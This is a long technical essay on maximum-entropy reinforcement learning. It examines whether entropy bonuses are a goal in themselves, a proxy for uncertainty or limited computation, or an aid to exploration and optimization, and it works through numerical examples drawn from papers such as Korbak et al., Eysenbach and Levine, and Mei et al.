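Maximizing reward alone puts all the probability on reply C. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from the more familiar problems of poor exploration and a flawed reward. Better exploration wouldn't prevent it, because the collapsed policy is optimal. A better reward wouldn't prevent it either. They write that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text were truly the best, they would not want the model to produce only that text.

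Entropy is part of the goal if designers want variety for its own sake. Expected reward is an average of the rewards of individual texts, and an average can't be higher than its highest member. So no reward for individual texts can make a mixture of texts strictly better than the best one. Someone who runs a story-writing program might agree that one story is the best for any single reader and still dislike a program that gives it to everyone. To express this preference, the objective needs a term that depends on the probabilities of the texts.

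This is a better argument for a spread term than the derivation from inference, but it supports resemblance to a target, which need not be very random. If two replies earn the same reward and the prior gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the KL penalty leaves those probabilities unchanged, with an entropy of 0.056 nats. An entropy bonus would move both to 0.5, raising the entropy to 0.693 nats. A designer who wanted to preserve the original model's behavior would regard that change as damage.

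The exponential is also less arbitrary here if r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that text x is inoffensive. Then exp(r(x)) is that probability, and at β = 1 the posterior is the original model's distribution over texts, given that they are inoffensive. If the model produces two sentences with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their chances of being inoffensive are 0.5 and 1, their posterior probabilities are 0.43 and 0.57. Sampling from the original model and discarding each text with the probability that it is offensive would give the same result.

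A score for how much people like a text has no such meaning, so someone has to choose β. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on settings of this kind. The equivalence also doesn't cover all of actual practice. Developers can limit the drift from the original model by stopping training early instead of adding a penalty, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result holds in that case.

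Korbak and colleagues also argue from empirical results that the usual KL-penalized method succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Training on reward alone makes text repetitive and less fluent. Generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to the KL-penalized method. This is reasonable evidence about what makes the text good, but it can't settle whether the distribution is valuable apart from the good text.

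Their treatment of translation and summarization suggests that the answer depends on the task. They accept that users may want only the single best output in these tasks, so they defend the full distribution as a means. It lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and methods that draw on all of it often find better outputs than the single most probable one. For open-ended writing, they rely on the preference itself, though a designer might hold that preference only because readers like variety. The same question arises for methods that sample outputs in proportion to reward.

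### Entropy as the agent's own end

The maximum occupancy principle removes reward from the objective. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Communications* in 2024) proposes it as a theory of behaviour. Animals and infants move, babble and explore in ways that seem to have little to do with external reward. On this theory, the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, and an animal eats so that it can keep moving. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) says this inverts the traditional picture, in which curiosity evolved to serve reward.

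The agent maximizes

V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The first entropy is the policy entropy. The second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has chosen its action. Here β is the weight on this second entropy, not on a KL penalty. If β is zero, the objective reduces to the MaxEnt objective with every task reward set to zero.

Why entropy, and not some other measure of variety? Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues start from four conditions on the "occupancy gain" from a transition:

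- It depends only on the transition's probability.
- It is larger for rarer transitions.
- It varies smoothly with the probability.
- The expected gain over a two-step path is the sum of the expected gains of its steps.

They prove that only −k log p, with k positive, meets all four conditions. The last condition largely determines this form, because probabilities multiply along a path while gains have to add. For example, a step with probability 1/2 followed by one with probability 1/4 makes a path with probability 1/8, and with k = 1 the gains of the two steps add up to that of the path, since log 2 + log 4 = log 8. The average of −log p is entropy, so entropy is the only measure of occupancy that satisfies the conditions.

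Like the inference derivation, the theorem gives a measure of the goal once someone has adopted it. It also leaves open how to weight actions and state changes. The probability of a path treats the two alike, which corresponds to equal weights, but the paper lets the weights α and β differ, which changes how the agents behave.

An agent with this objective avoids death without any reward for living. A dead agent can do only one thing, so its future entropy is zero. With nine actions and γ = 0.99, a living agent could collect discounted entropy of up to (log 9)/(1 − 0.99), or about 220. The researchers compared these agents in simulations with reward maximizers that took a random action at a fixed rate. They set the rate so that both types survived about equally long.

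In a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner, agents lost a unit of energy per step and died when it ran out. The occupancy agent roamed all four rooms, and when its energy was low, it went to the food with almost no randomness. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source, and an agent that moved purely at random died before seeing much of the grid.

The second environment had a mouse, a cat that chased it, and an obstacle. The occupancy agent, playing the mouse, lured the cat around the obstacle to clear its path to the food, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for each step it survived made 90% of its circuits clockwise. Another environment had a cart with a hinged pole, and the episode ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees. The agent rewarded for survival held the pole nearly upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from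 side to side. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot using SAC with all rewards set to zero. The robot learned to stay on its feet, walk, jump and spin. When they added food and hunger, it walked straight to the food and wandered off afterwards.

In another simulation, the agent could open or shut a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly always with β = 1, because the pet's movements then counted towards the entropy of the next state. The paper calls this a basic form of altruism. But the same weight can draw an agent to a room where its actions have random effects, although sufficiently far-sighted agents spent less time there.

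These experiments show that an agent can pursue entropy alone and still look purposeful. The comparison somewhat favours this agent, because the others had to get their variety from random actions taken at a fixed rate, even in danger. Much of the apparent purpose also comes from the environment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that energy levels and deadly states are critical for interesting behaviour, and that in open space with few constraints the best policy is a random walk. They object that rewards are often arbitrary, since a designer could reward a robot vacuum cleaner for the weight of dust, its volume or energy efficiency. Their principle avoids that decision, but a robot that followed it would have no reason to clean unless its survival depended on dust.

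Their argument against reward also doesn't fully support the case they build on it. They say few people would agree that the sole goal of living things is money or food. That's true, but someone who values friendship or play can reject that idea without valuing entropy.

Another problem with treating entropy as a final end is that it depends on how one describes the actions. If an agent gets a second button that does the same thing as the first, its action entropy can rise even though it can't do anything new. With continuous actions, the units matter too. A uniform choice of torque between −1 and 1 has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If an engineer measures the same torque in units four times as large, the range runs from −0.25 to 0.25 and the entropy is −0.69. Each further step then lowers the total, so a robot that scores zero after a fall would get a higher total by falling. The theorem covers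 only finite sets of actions and states, where entropy is never negative.

One possible fix is to measure entropy relative to a default policy, as Korbak and colleagues do, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reject that as self-defeating. If the default is uniform, the agent gets its highest possible score, zero, by copying it at every step, so it becomes a random walker that doesn't avoid death. In the hallway where every door is worth 1, it would choose each room half the time, while the agent with plain entropy goes right four times in five. Relative entropy therefore rewards keeping to a given distribution, while plain entropy rewards having many options.

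*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that can't observe the full state and compares the behaviour it produces with the behaviour other theories produce.

### Randomizing as a preference

A mixture of options can be better than the best option in it if the mixture's value isn't the average of the values of its parts. Someone who objects that wanting randomness makes no sense might be assuming that it is. Decision theorists have long studied people who don't value mixtures this way, and Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) worked out what their choices would look like in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*.

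In their model, a person facing a menu of options picks the probabilities p(z) that maximize

Σ_z [ u(z) p(z) − c( p(z) ) ]

where u(z) is the utility of option z and c is a convex function that can make randomizing worthwhile. If c(p) = α p log p, this is expected utility plus α times entropy. The solution is the exponential rule again, which economists call logit choice.

The main theorem assumes that every option has a positive probability of being chosen and that one can observe choices from all menus of two and three options. A person's choices then fit the model for some u and c exactly when they satisfy a condition called acyclicity. Among other things, this means that someone who picks tea more often than coffee from one menu never picks coffee more often than tea from another. Acyclicity extends a standard test of consistency for people who choose without randomness, so a taste for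 randomizing can be as consistent as any other preference.

A taste for entropy in particular also requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to be the same in every menu. If tea has a utility of 2 and coffee 1, then at α = 1 a person picks tea 73.1% of the time. Adding water with a utility of 1 lowers tea to 57.6% and coffee to 21.2%, but tea remains 2.72 times as likely as coffee. Other functions c allow the ratio to change, so a person can have a consistent taste for randomness that isn't a taste for entropy.

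Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes randomized deliberately. But the same choice probabilities have other explanations. A person may find it hard to avoid mistakes, or may randomize to guard against being wrong about their own utility. Logit choice can also arise when a person's utilities fluctuate at random and they always take the option that is best at the time. The theorem shows that a person could want entropy, but we can't tell from this kind of choice data whether they do.

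It also doesn't cover everything a MaxEnt agent does. The hallway agent goes right because it will have more choices there, which is a preference for larger menus. According to the paper, a person's choices from one menu at a time can't show whether they have that preference.

### Giving up return for entropy

The MaxEnt-optimal policy gives up reward for entropy even after training is over. In the single choice between rewards of 2 and 1, the optimal policy at α = 1 gives up 0.269 in expected reward, although the agent knows both rewards. It has nothing left to explore, no later task to prepare for and no opponent to confuse, so the entropy brings no further return.

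Korbak and colleagues say that a KL penalty also almost always requires sacrificing some reward. The occupancy agent goes further and would give up any amount of task reward that didn't help it keep moving.

Two designers who use the same rewards and temperature have the same optimal policy, even if one adds entropy to improve exploration and the other because they like varied behaviour. Entropy is then part of the training objective, and the policy behaves as if entropy were part of its goal, whether or not the designer wanted it for its own sake. At any positive temperature α, the agent will give up reward whenever it gains more than 1/α nats of entropy for each unit lost.

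## The case that entropy stands in for uncertainty or limited computation

A MaxEnt agent choosing between known rewards of 2 and 1 sometimes takes the worse one. This randomness may be a response to something the two rewards leave out, rather than a goal in itself. The designer may be unsure which task the agent should do, or working out the best action may use up limited computation. On this view, the real problem contains no entropy term, and entropy appears only in solving it.

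### An agent that doesn't know its task

In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) look for a problem of this kind because they find the usual reasons for entropy unconvincing. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train a stochastic policy without an entropy term, so wanting exploration doesn't explain the term. The derivation from inference avoids excessive risk-taking only by restricting what the algorithm maximizes, which suggests to them that maximizing the likelihood was never the goal.

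Their simplest example is a cookie hidden in one of two jars. Someone who always looks in the left jar will never find it if it is in the right one. They call the general version a meta-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters, and here the hidden part is the task. A target trajectory τ* is drawn once from a distribution p and then stays fixed. The agent's only knowledge of the target is p. It follows the same policy in every episode until it produces the target, and the objective is to do this in as few episodes as possible.

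If the policy produces the target with probability π(τ*), success takes 1/π(τ*) episodes on average. Averaging over the belief gives the quantity to minimize, which Eysenbach and Levine call regret:

Regret(π) = Σ p(τ) / π(τ)

Suppose the first of two actions is the right one with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. If the agent takes the first with probability q on every try, the average number of tries is

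0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q)

Always taking the first action works at once 80% of the time and never works the other 20%, so the average number of tries is infinite. Choosing with a fair coin takes 2 tries on average. The best strategy is to choose the first action with probability q = 2/3, which takes an average of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 tries.

In general, π should be proportional to the square root of p. The expected number of tries is lowest when p/π² is the same for every target, since otherwise the agent could save tries by moving a little probability to a target where the ratio is higher. Here the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2 to 1.

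This is also a MaxEnt-optimal policy. If the reward for each action is ½ log p and the temperature is 1, the exponential rule gives exp(½ log p), which is √p. If the reward is log p instead, the temperature must be 2 to give the same policy. So once the reward is a log-probability, the problem determines the temperature. A designer who used log p and set the temperature α to 0.1 would get an agent that takes the first action almost every time and needs about 210,000 tries on average.

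For tasks that last several steps, the proof assumes that some policy can produce trajectories in the required proportions. Random events in the environment may make this impossible. Eysenbach and Levine show that such a policy exists when only the final state and action matter and the agent can reach each possible goal with certainty.

Eysenbach and Levine checked the result on ten bandit problems, which are one-step problems whose actions are called arms. Each had five arms and a belief p drawn at random from all possible beliefs. When the agent pulled an arm, it observed ½ log p for that arm plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. It chose arms with probability proportional to the exponential of its current reward estimates. They divided the agent's regret by the lowest regret possible for that problem, and this score converged to 1, the best possible value. But they had supplied the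 right reward by hand, and the agent learned from that reward, not from searching for a hidden arm. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show that rewards in practice have this form.

They concede that their proof doesn't say where such a reward would come from, but argue that MaxEnt methods will minimize regret in *some* hidden-task problem, which could explain why the methods perform well. That is a weak claim, because in a one-step problem any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for the belief p ∝ π². Even a fair coin toss is the best policy for someone who thinks the two tasks are equally likely. The agent choosing between rewards of 2 and 1 at α = 1 acts optimally for a belief of 0.88 and 0.12, but the rewards give no evidence that anyone holds that belief.

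### What the retry result assumes

Eysenbach and Levine compare the agent to a physician who tries treatments on a patient with an unknown illness and wants to minimize the number of visits. A real physician would remember which drug failed last week. Memory removes the reason to randomize, as the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 shows:

| Situation | Best strategy | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
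| Same task throughout, no memory of failures | Likelier action two thirds of the time | 1.8 |
| Same task throughout, failures remembered | Likelier action, then the other | 1.2 |
| New task drawn before every try | Likelier action every time | 1.25 |

They call the lack of memory an "admittedly strong" assumption and defend it as realistic where failure provides no information about the true task. But in their own set-up, a failure does provide information, because it rules out the trajectory the agent just tried. Where failure is uninformative, such as when a new task is drawn at random each time, the agent should always take the action more likely to succeed.

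The result also holds only if the agent has more than one try. Randomizing at 2/3 lowers the chance of success from 80% to 60% with a single try, but raises it to about 82% with two.

Some of these conditions hold in practice. A standard policy network chooses actions from the current state alone, with no memory of earlier episodes. Eysenbach and Levine also argue that in most problems where people might want to use reinforcement learning, the true reward is hidden and the stated one is an imperfect belief about the goal. A household robot, for example, has to infer what its user wants. That description is reasonable for a household robot, but much of the evidence for entropy comes from simulated robots with a known reward based on forward speed, which is not the logarithm of a probability.

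People and many animals match probabilities, choosing each option about as often as it pays off. Eysenbach and Levine see this as further support, and suggest that evolution favoured creatures that handled uncertainty well. In one comparison they cite, Yale students nearly always matched, while rats almost always took the better option. But in the retry problem, an agent that matched its belief, with q = 0.8, would need 2 tries on average, the same as with a fair coin. So the retry result doesn't explain why matching would be the best strategy.

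An agent that is uncertain about its task may still need randomness in only a few states. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) studies agents that are unsure which environment they are in. The best memoryless policy can be random where uncertainty is high and deterministic elsewhere. The paper proves that in some of these problems, a policy that is random without regard to uncertainty gets only a tiny fraction of the best policy's advantage over choosing uniformly at random. A fully deterministic policy is also suboptimal in those problems.

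Suppose a robot has to take 20 steps along a familiar ledge to reach two doors, and it doesn't know which one opens. If acting randomly gives it a 5% chance of falling at each step, it reaches the doors only 36% of the time. It needs to act randomly at the doors but not on the ledge. A MaxEnt agent would act less randomly on the ledge if a fall were bad enough, but only because it responds to differences in value. The entropy term doesn't measure how certain those values are.

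### Entropy as the price of information

An agent can also know its task but lack the time or information to find the best action. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that has to choose which way to flee. The predator would probably eat it before it could consider every path.

They describe a decision as a change from a default behaviour to a final one. The agent maximizes expected utility minus a KL penalty on this change, as in the objective that Korbak and colleagues study, but here the penalty represents the information processing that the change requires. Its weight is 1/β, where β measures the agent's resources. As β grows, the agent approaches choosing the best option with certainty, and as β falls to zero, it keeps to its default. If the default is uniform, this is the one-step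 MaxEnt objective with α = 1/β, apart from a constant.

They derive the logarithm in this cost from conditions very similar to those that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used to define occupancy. But the occupancy theory rewards an agent for taking improbable paths, while this one penalizes it for making improbable events happen. The conditions that produce the logarithm therefore don't determine whether −log p should be treated as a reward or a cost.

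Ortega and Braun use physics to motivate the coefficient 1/β. Pushing a gas molecule into one part of a box takes work proportional to the information this fixes. Turning a coin or a train to face one way can fix the same amount of information, but turning the train takes more work. On this reading, 1/β converts information into the work the agent has to do, so one could in principle measure it.

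An agent that tries to balance reward against computation faces a well-known paradox, because finding the ideal trade-off may be harder than finding the best action. One proposed answer is that the agent searches at random until its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits. An observer can then describe the results with a probability distribution.

Suppose an agent choosing between rewards of 2 and 1 repeatedly draws one of the two actions at random and keeps the best it has seen. After m draws, it has found the better action with probability 1 − 0.5ᵐ. If each draw subtracts 0.1 from its reward, it should stop after three draws, and it then takes the better action 87.5% of the time, like a MaxEnt agent at α = 0.51. If the rewards were 20 and 10 and each draw still subtracted 0.1, it should stop after six, which corresponds to α = 2.4, so no fixed temperature describes this agent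 in both tasks. Ortega and Braun prove that the exponential rule closely approximates the outcome of such a search when there are many draws, but with that many draws the rule and the search both give the best option almost all the probability.

They leave to future work how their cost relates to running time and memory, the usual measures of computation. That matters for reinforcement learning because the randomness of a trained SAC policy doesn't save computation. The network does the same calculations whether the robot then samples an action or takes the mean, and sampling adds a step.

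Economists have a more specific account of the cost, called rational inattention, in which the agent pays to learn what its options are worth. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, let the agent choose any way of studying the options before it acts. The price is λ for each unit by which study reduces the entropy of its beliefs, and that reduction is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions it has to ask. The best strategy gives

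P(i) = P₀(i) exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P₀(j) exp(vⱼ/λ)

where vᵢ is the true payoff of option i and P₀(i) is how often the agent chooses it on average, before any study. If the agent can't tell the options apart beforehand, the P₀ terms are equal and cancel. The exponential rule remains, with λ as its temperature.

Suppose the agent knows that one action gives a reward of 2 and the other 1, but not which is which. Without study, its average reward is 1.5. At λ = 1, finding out for certain carries a penalty of log 2, or 0.693, which leaves 1.307. The agent does best by studying just enough to pick the better action 73.1% of the time, which carries a penalty of 0.111 and leaves an average of 1.620. The MaxEnt agent at α = 1 also picks the better action 73.1% of the time.

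The inattentive agent always takes the action that looks best given what it has learned, and its mistakes come from having learned too little. Randomizing after learning would only lower its payoff. A MaxEnt agent, by contrast, may still sample its action when it knows the values of both actions exactly.

They also treat duplicates differently. If someone adds a second copy of the action worth 1, the MaxEnt agent takes the better action less often. Matějka and McKay prove that an inattentive agent ignores a duplicate if it knows the two actions are the same. In the hallway where every door gives a reward of 1, an inattentive agent that knew the doors were equivalent would have no reason to prefer the room with four doors.

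The exponential rule also depends on measuring information by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other information costs lead to other choice rules. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) reviews predictions from the entropy cost that trade data and experiments support, along with the objection that this cost ignores how similar two situations are. It is harder to tell 49 dots from 51 than 20 from 80, but the entropy cost does not reflect this difference. A designer could therefore have good evidence that information is costly and still lack a reason to measure that cost with entropy.

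### Caution while estimates are noisy

During training, an agent that has seen little data is uncertain about values. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, address this uncertainty by penalizing deterministic policies. They start from a flaw in Q-learning, which estimates the value of a state as the highest Q among its actions. If the estimates are noisy, the highest one is probably too high, just as the winner of an auction has probably overestimated what the prize is worth.

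For example, suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so on average Q-learning puts the state's value at 0.5. The error then spreads to earlier states, and the agent has to unlearn it.

Fox and colleagues call their method G-learning. It replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp like the one in the soft Bellman equation. Written for rewards instead of the costs they use, it is

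V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ ρ(a|s) exp( β G(s, a) )

where G is the estimated value of an action, including the penalty on later steps, and ρ is a default policy, uniform in their experiments. At β = 1, the average error in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.22. At β = 0, V is just the average over the default policy and the error disappears. But averaging is wrong when the actions really differ. With exact values of 2 and 1, the state is worth 2 to an agent that acts well, while the formula gives 1.62 at β = 1 and 1.5 at β = 0.

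A low β therefore suits the start of training and a high β suits the end. Fox and colleagues prove that at each point some β makes the update unbiased, because the error changes continuously from negative to positive as β rises, but their proof doesn't provide a way to find that β. In practice they increase β in proportion to the number of updates t, setting β = kt, so the temperature 1/β falls towards zero and G-learning turns into ordinary Q-learning.

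They tested this in an 8-by-8 gridworld where the agent sometimes slid to a neighbouring square, averaging 100 runs of 250,000 updates. When the reward for each step was also noisy, G-learning had less bias, smaller errors in its estimated values and a better learned policy than all five alternatives. A version that kept β at zero throughout did better than Q-learning early on and then got worse. This is good evidence that delaying commitment helps while values are uncertain. The penalty stops being useful once the estimates are good, so entropy here is a temporary means.

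### How researchers set the temperature

If entropy stood in for uncertainty or limited computation, researchers would probably measure that quantity and set α from it. G-learning partly fits this expectation. Fox and colleagues used five preliminary runs to choose the k with the lowest cost in each environment. The chosen k was 10⁻³ when step costs were fixed, 10⁻⁴ when they were noisy and 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the noisiest gridworlds. The penalty thus lasted longer where estimates were less reliable, as the theory predicts.

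But the smallest k by far, 10⁻⁶, was for a walk beside a cliff in which neither the moves nor the costs were random. The agent took a random exploratory action on 10% of its steps, and the penalty kept it away from the edge, where random actions lead to high costs. Fox and colleagues count the variability from exploration as the noise here. Evidently, a k tuned for low cost can achieve it by making the route safer as well as by making the estimates less biased.

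They also tried setting β from a running average of the Bellman error, the gap between an estimate and the target of its update. This made the temperature depend on something the agent measures, and the results were similar. *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives each state its own temperature, based on an approximate count of how often the agent has updated that state's value. According to the paper, most MaxEnt algorithms keep the temperature constant throughout training, which may not reflect how confidence in the estimates changes.

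Automatic tuning in SAC doesn't connect the temperature to uncertainty or limited computation. The entropy target is predefined, as *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) notes, so the temperature would respond the same way if every value estimate were perfect. By contrast, *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) treats the unit cost of information as a property of the person and the situation, which economists can estimate from choices. This cost can be lower where information is clearly organized.

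So the uncertainty is real in some tasks and absent in others, and the usual ways of setting α don't depend on which kind of task it is. Where the uncertainty is real and α does follow from it, entropy is part of the solution to a goal defined without it, such as few failed tries or the highest payoff after a penalty for information. The designer then can't choose the weight on entropy freely, because too much randomness also causes more failed tries or lowers the payoff.

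In the retry problem, entropy is a means that the agent still needs after training. Without randomness, the agent might repeat the same failure forever, so a designer with this problem should test the policy with its randomness on. Researchers who score SAC by its mean action turn that randomness off, so they are not treating SAC as a solution to the retry problem.

The designer would also prefer not to need entropy. An agent that is told its task, or that remembers what has failed, needs fewer tries and no randomness. Someone who valued entropy for its own sake would have to consider this improvement partly a loss.

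## Exploration and easier optimization during training

Haarnoja and colleagues list better exploration as the first benefit and better convergence as the last. These are different claims, though researchers often treat them as one. An agent explores when it tries actions whose results it doesn't yet know. An objective is easy to optimize when small changes to a poor policy raise its score and lead towards a good one. Even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can get stuck at a poor policy, so experiments can separate the two effects.

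### Robots with two ways to go

Haarnoja and colleagues tested exploration with two simulated robots. One was a swimming snake rewarded for its speed, whether forward or backward, with a larger reward for crossing a finish line ahead of it. Until the snake found the line, both directions were equally good, so it did best to keep trying both. The other was a four-legged robot that had to walk through a maze to a target. The maze's two passages looked identical at first, but a barrier blocked the upper one.

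They compared soft Q-learning, their MaxEnt algorithm, with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains a policy to output the single action with the highest Q. The policy learned to swim forward in all the soft Q-learning runs and 80% of the DDPG runs. In the maze, it found the open passage in all the soft Q-learning runs and 60% of the DDPG runs. The paper mentions only "several runs" of each algorithm, so the DDPG percentages could represent as few as five runs per task, with four successes in swimming and three in the maze.

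The exponential rule shows why entropy might help here. Suppose a small error gives the snake a Q-value of 10 for swimming forward and 10.1 for swimming backward. A policy that takes the action with the highest Q will always swim backward. At α = 0.1, the temperature in these experiments, the MaxEnt policy still swims forward 27% of the time and can discover the finish line. But if the error were 1, it would swim forward only about once in 22,000 choices. Entropy keeps an agent trying options whose Q-values are within a few multiples of α of the highest.

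However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of the entropy term. Soft Q-learning also has a policy network that can give high probability to several separate actions, while DDPG's network outputs one. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that DDPG with a soft critic would be an intermediate algorithm, but they didn't test it, so we can't tell how much the critic and the policy network each contributed. Both algorithms also added the same kind of slowly drifting noise to their actions, so DDPG explored randomly too, and entropy wasn't the only source of exploration in soft Q-learning.

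### Entropy when there is nothing to discover

Ahmed and colleagues removed the need for exploration. Their agent started in the top-left corner of a 5-by-5 grid. Always moving down led to a good reward in one corner, and always moving right led to a worse one in another. Training normally estimates the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy, from the agent's experience. The researchers instead calculated it exactly from the rules of the grid. This calculation took both rewards into account, so the agent didn't have to discover them.

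About 25% of the random starting policies still ended at the worse reward, but none did with an entropy bonus that decayed during training. The bonus must have helped by changing the shape of the objective, because every run used the exact gradient, which rules out better exploration and less noisy estimates as explanations.

To see how, they made small random changes to the parameters of a policy stuck at the worse reward and recalculated its score. Without an entropy bonus, none of the sampled changes improved the score, which was almost flat around that policy. With the bonus, many of them did. They also scored policies on a straight line between the bad and good solutions. Under the ordinary objective, the score dropped sharply between the two before rising again. With the bonus and more random policies, a smooth path connected them, and in some cases the score rose all the way along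 it.

A simplified version of the grid shows why randomness could have this effect. Suppose the agent must move down four times in a row to reach the good corner. Learning to move down in one square helps only if the agent also moves down in the other three. If it moves down in each of those three with probability 0.01, the chance that it does so in all of them is one in a million, so a change in the remaining square has almost no effect on return. If it picks among its four actions with equal probability, the chance is one in 64, so training can improve one decision before the others are right.

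The results were less uniform for simulated robots. Ahmed and colleagues trained Hopper, which has one leg, and Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which have two, using policies that draw actions from a bell curve. They fixed the width of the curve throughout training and used no entropy bonus. Widening the curve from 0.1 to 1 adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, of entropy for each motor. They tested the trained policies with the noise switched off.

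On Hopper and Walker2d, the wider curves sped up learning, and the final policies earned 2 to 8 times as much reward as those trained at a width of 0.1. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times larger at a width of 1 than at 0.1. With a narrow curve, the curvature of the objective fluctuated sharply during training, which makes large updates risky. On HalfCheetah, the width barely affected these fluctuations, and every width led to a similar final reward.

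The researchers averaged only five runs per setting and acknowledge that this limits fine comparisons. They also couldn't fully separate exploration from smoothing in these tasks, as they could in the grid, because a wider curve both changes the objective and makes the robot try more varied actions. The study does show that the smoothing effect depends on the task. The researchers note that they would have reached a different conclusion about entropy if they had tested only Hopper and Walker2d.

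### Faster convergence to a different optimum

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, turned the claim about easier optimization into theorems. They study policies that store a number θ(a) for each action and choose actions with probability proportional to exp(θ(a)). As in the grid experiment, training has the exact gradient. In a one-step problem, each update changes θ(a) in proportion to

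π(a) × ( r(a) − average reward )

Because of the factor π(a), an action that the policy rarely takes gets only a tiny update, even if it is the best one. In one of their examples, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 gets close to the optimum within 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the second-best action starts out more likely than the best one and soon dominates. The policy then needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

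An entropy bonus changes the update to

π(a) × ( r(a) − α log π(a) − the average of this quantity )

The entropy term, −α log π(a), grows as an action becomes rarer and pushes its probability back up. Suppose the policy is stuck with a probability of 0.998 on the second-best action and 0.001 on each of the others, including the best. With α = 0.1, the entropy term makes the update to the best action about eight times larger.

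Mei and colleagues prove that without entropy, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, and that the method without entropy can't improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. With entropy, the gap shrinks exponentially. Making the gap ten times smaller takes ten times as many updates at the 1/t rate, but only a fixed number of extra updates at the exponential rate.

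Adding entropy makes the slope of the objective fade more slowly near the optimum. Without entropy, the slope is roughly proportional to the remaining gap, whereas with entropy it is at least proportional to the square root of the gap. At a gap of 0.0001, the square root is 0.01, so training has a much stronger signal to follow.

But the exponential rate applies to the gap from the best value of return *plus entropy*. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and a temperature of α = 0.1, training with entropy converges to a policy that takes the best action 73% of the time and loses about 0.027 in expected reward. Further training at the same temperature won't remove this loss. For training without entropy, their theorem guarantees that a policy that starts with equal probabilities loses at most 45/t after t updates. So after at most about 1,700 updates, the ordinary method earns more return than the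 policy the entropy method converges to.

Mei and colleagues discuss a two-stage remedy for one-step problems: train with entropy until the best action is the most probable, then switch entropy off. The final policy then converges to the best return, but the second stage returns to the 1/t rate. Entropy still gives the second stage a good starting point, since the best action can no longer have a tiny probability. The first stage can also be long. Their bound on its length grows like exp(1/α), which is about 22,000 at α = 0.1 and 485 million at α = 0.05. They also tried lowering the temperature gradually, but their proof for that is only partial.

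With exact gradients, a simpler way to avoid a bad start is to give every action the same initial probability. The best action's probability then rises from the first update. Mei and colleagues add that this isn't enough when training has only noisy estimates of the gradient, as it usually does.

For tasks with many states, the theorems also assume that training starts from every state with some positive probability. The paper calls this "sufficient exploration" and gives an example in which training never starts from one state and never improves the policy there. The theorems therefore describe optimization with the exploration problem already solved. The paper acknowledges this, calling its account of entropy as an aid to optimization "somewhat conflicting" with the common explanation that entropy helps by encouraging exploration.

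Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous actions. Under their assumptions, each update multiplies a combined measure of the remaining gap by the discount factor γ. The gap is again measured from the best value of return plus entropy. Their step size is inversely proportional to α, so the guarantee doesn't extend to α = 0.

### What action entropy ignores

Policy entropy doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts an agent could learn. So a MaxEnt agent choosing between two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1, takes the worse action as often after a million tries as after two. An efficient explorer would try the worse action often at first and then stop.

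The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, for example, handles the entropy term by adding random noise to each action, with a variance of 2α times the step size. The noise is the same size in familiar states as in new ones.

Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between two actions, and gets a reward only if all 20 are correct. A wrong choice doesn't end the episode. Before the agent has seen the reward, every action leads to no reward and the same future entropy. The MaxEnt policy therefore picks each action half the time at any positive temperature, so raising α doesn't help. It gets all 20 right with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. An agent that always repeated one wrong sequence would do worse, since it would never find the reward, but random choice is still impractical for long chains.

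The result changes if a wrong choice ends the episode. There are then only 21 possible routes, one for each place where the agent can fail and one for success. A MaxEnt agent that has learned how the chain works, but hasn't seen a reward, gives every route the same probability, so it reaches the end about once in 21 episodes. It does this because staying in the chain keeps more choices open. An agent with an entropy bonus for only the current step would still succeed about once in a million episodes. Future entropy can therefore help an agent find a reward that lies where it has many options, but it would just as readily draw the agent away from the reward if the wrong turn led to a room full of useless buttons.

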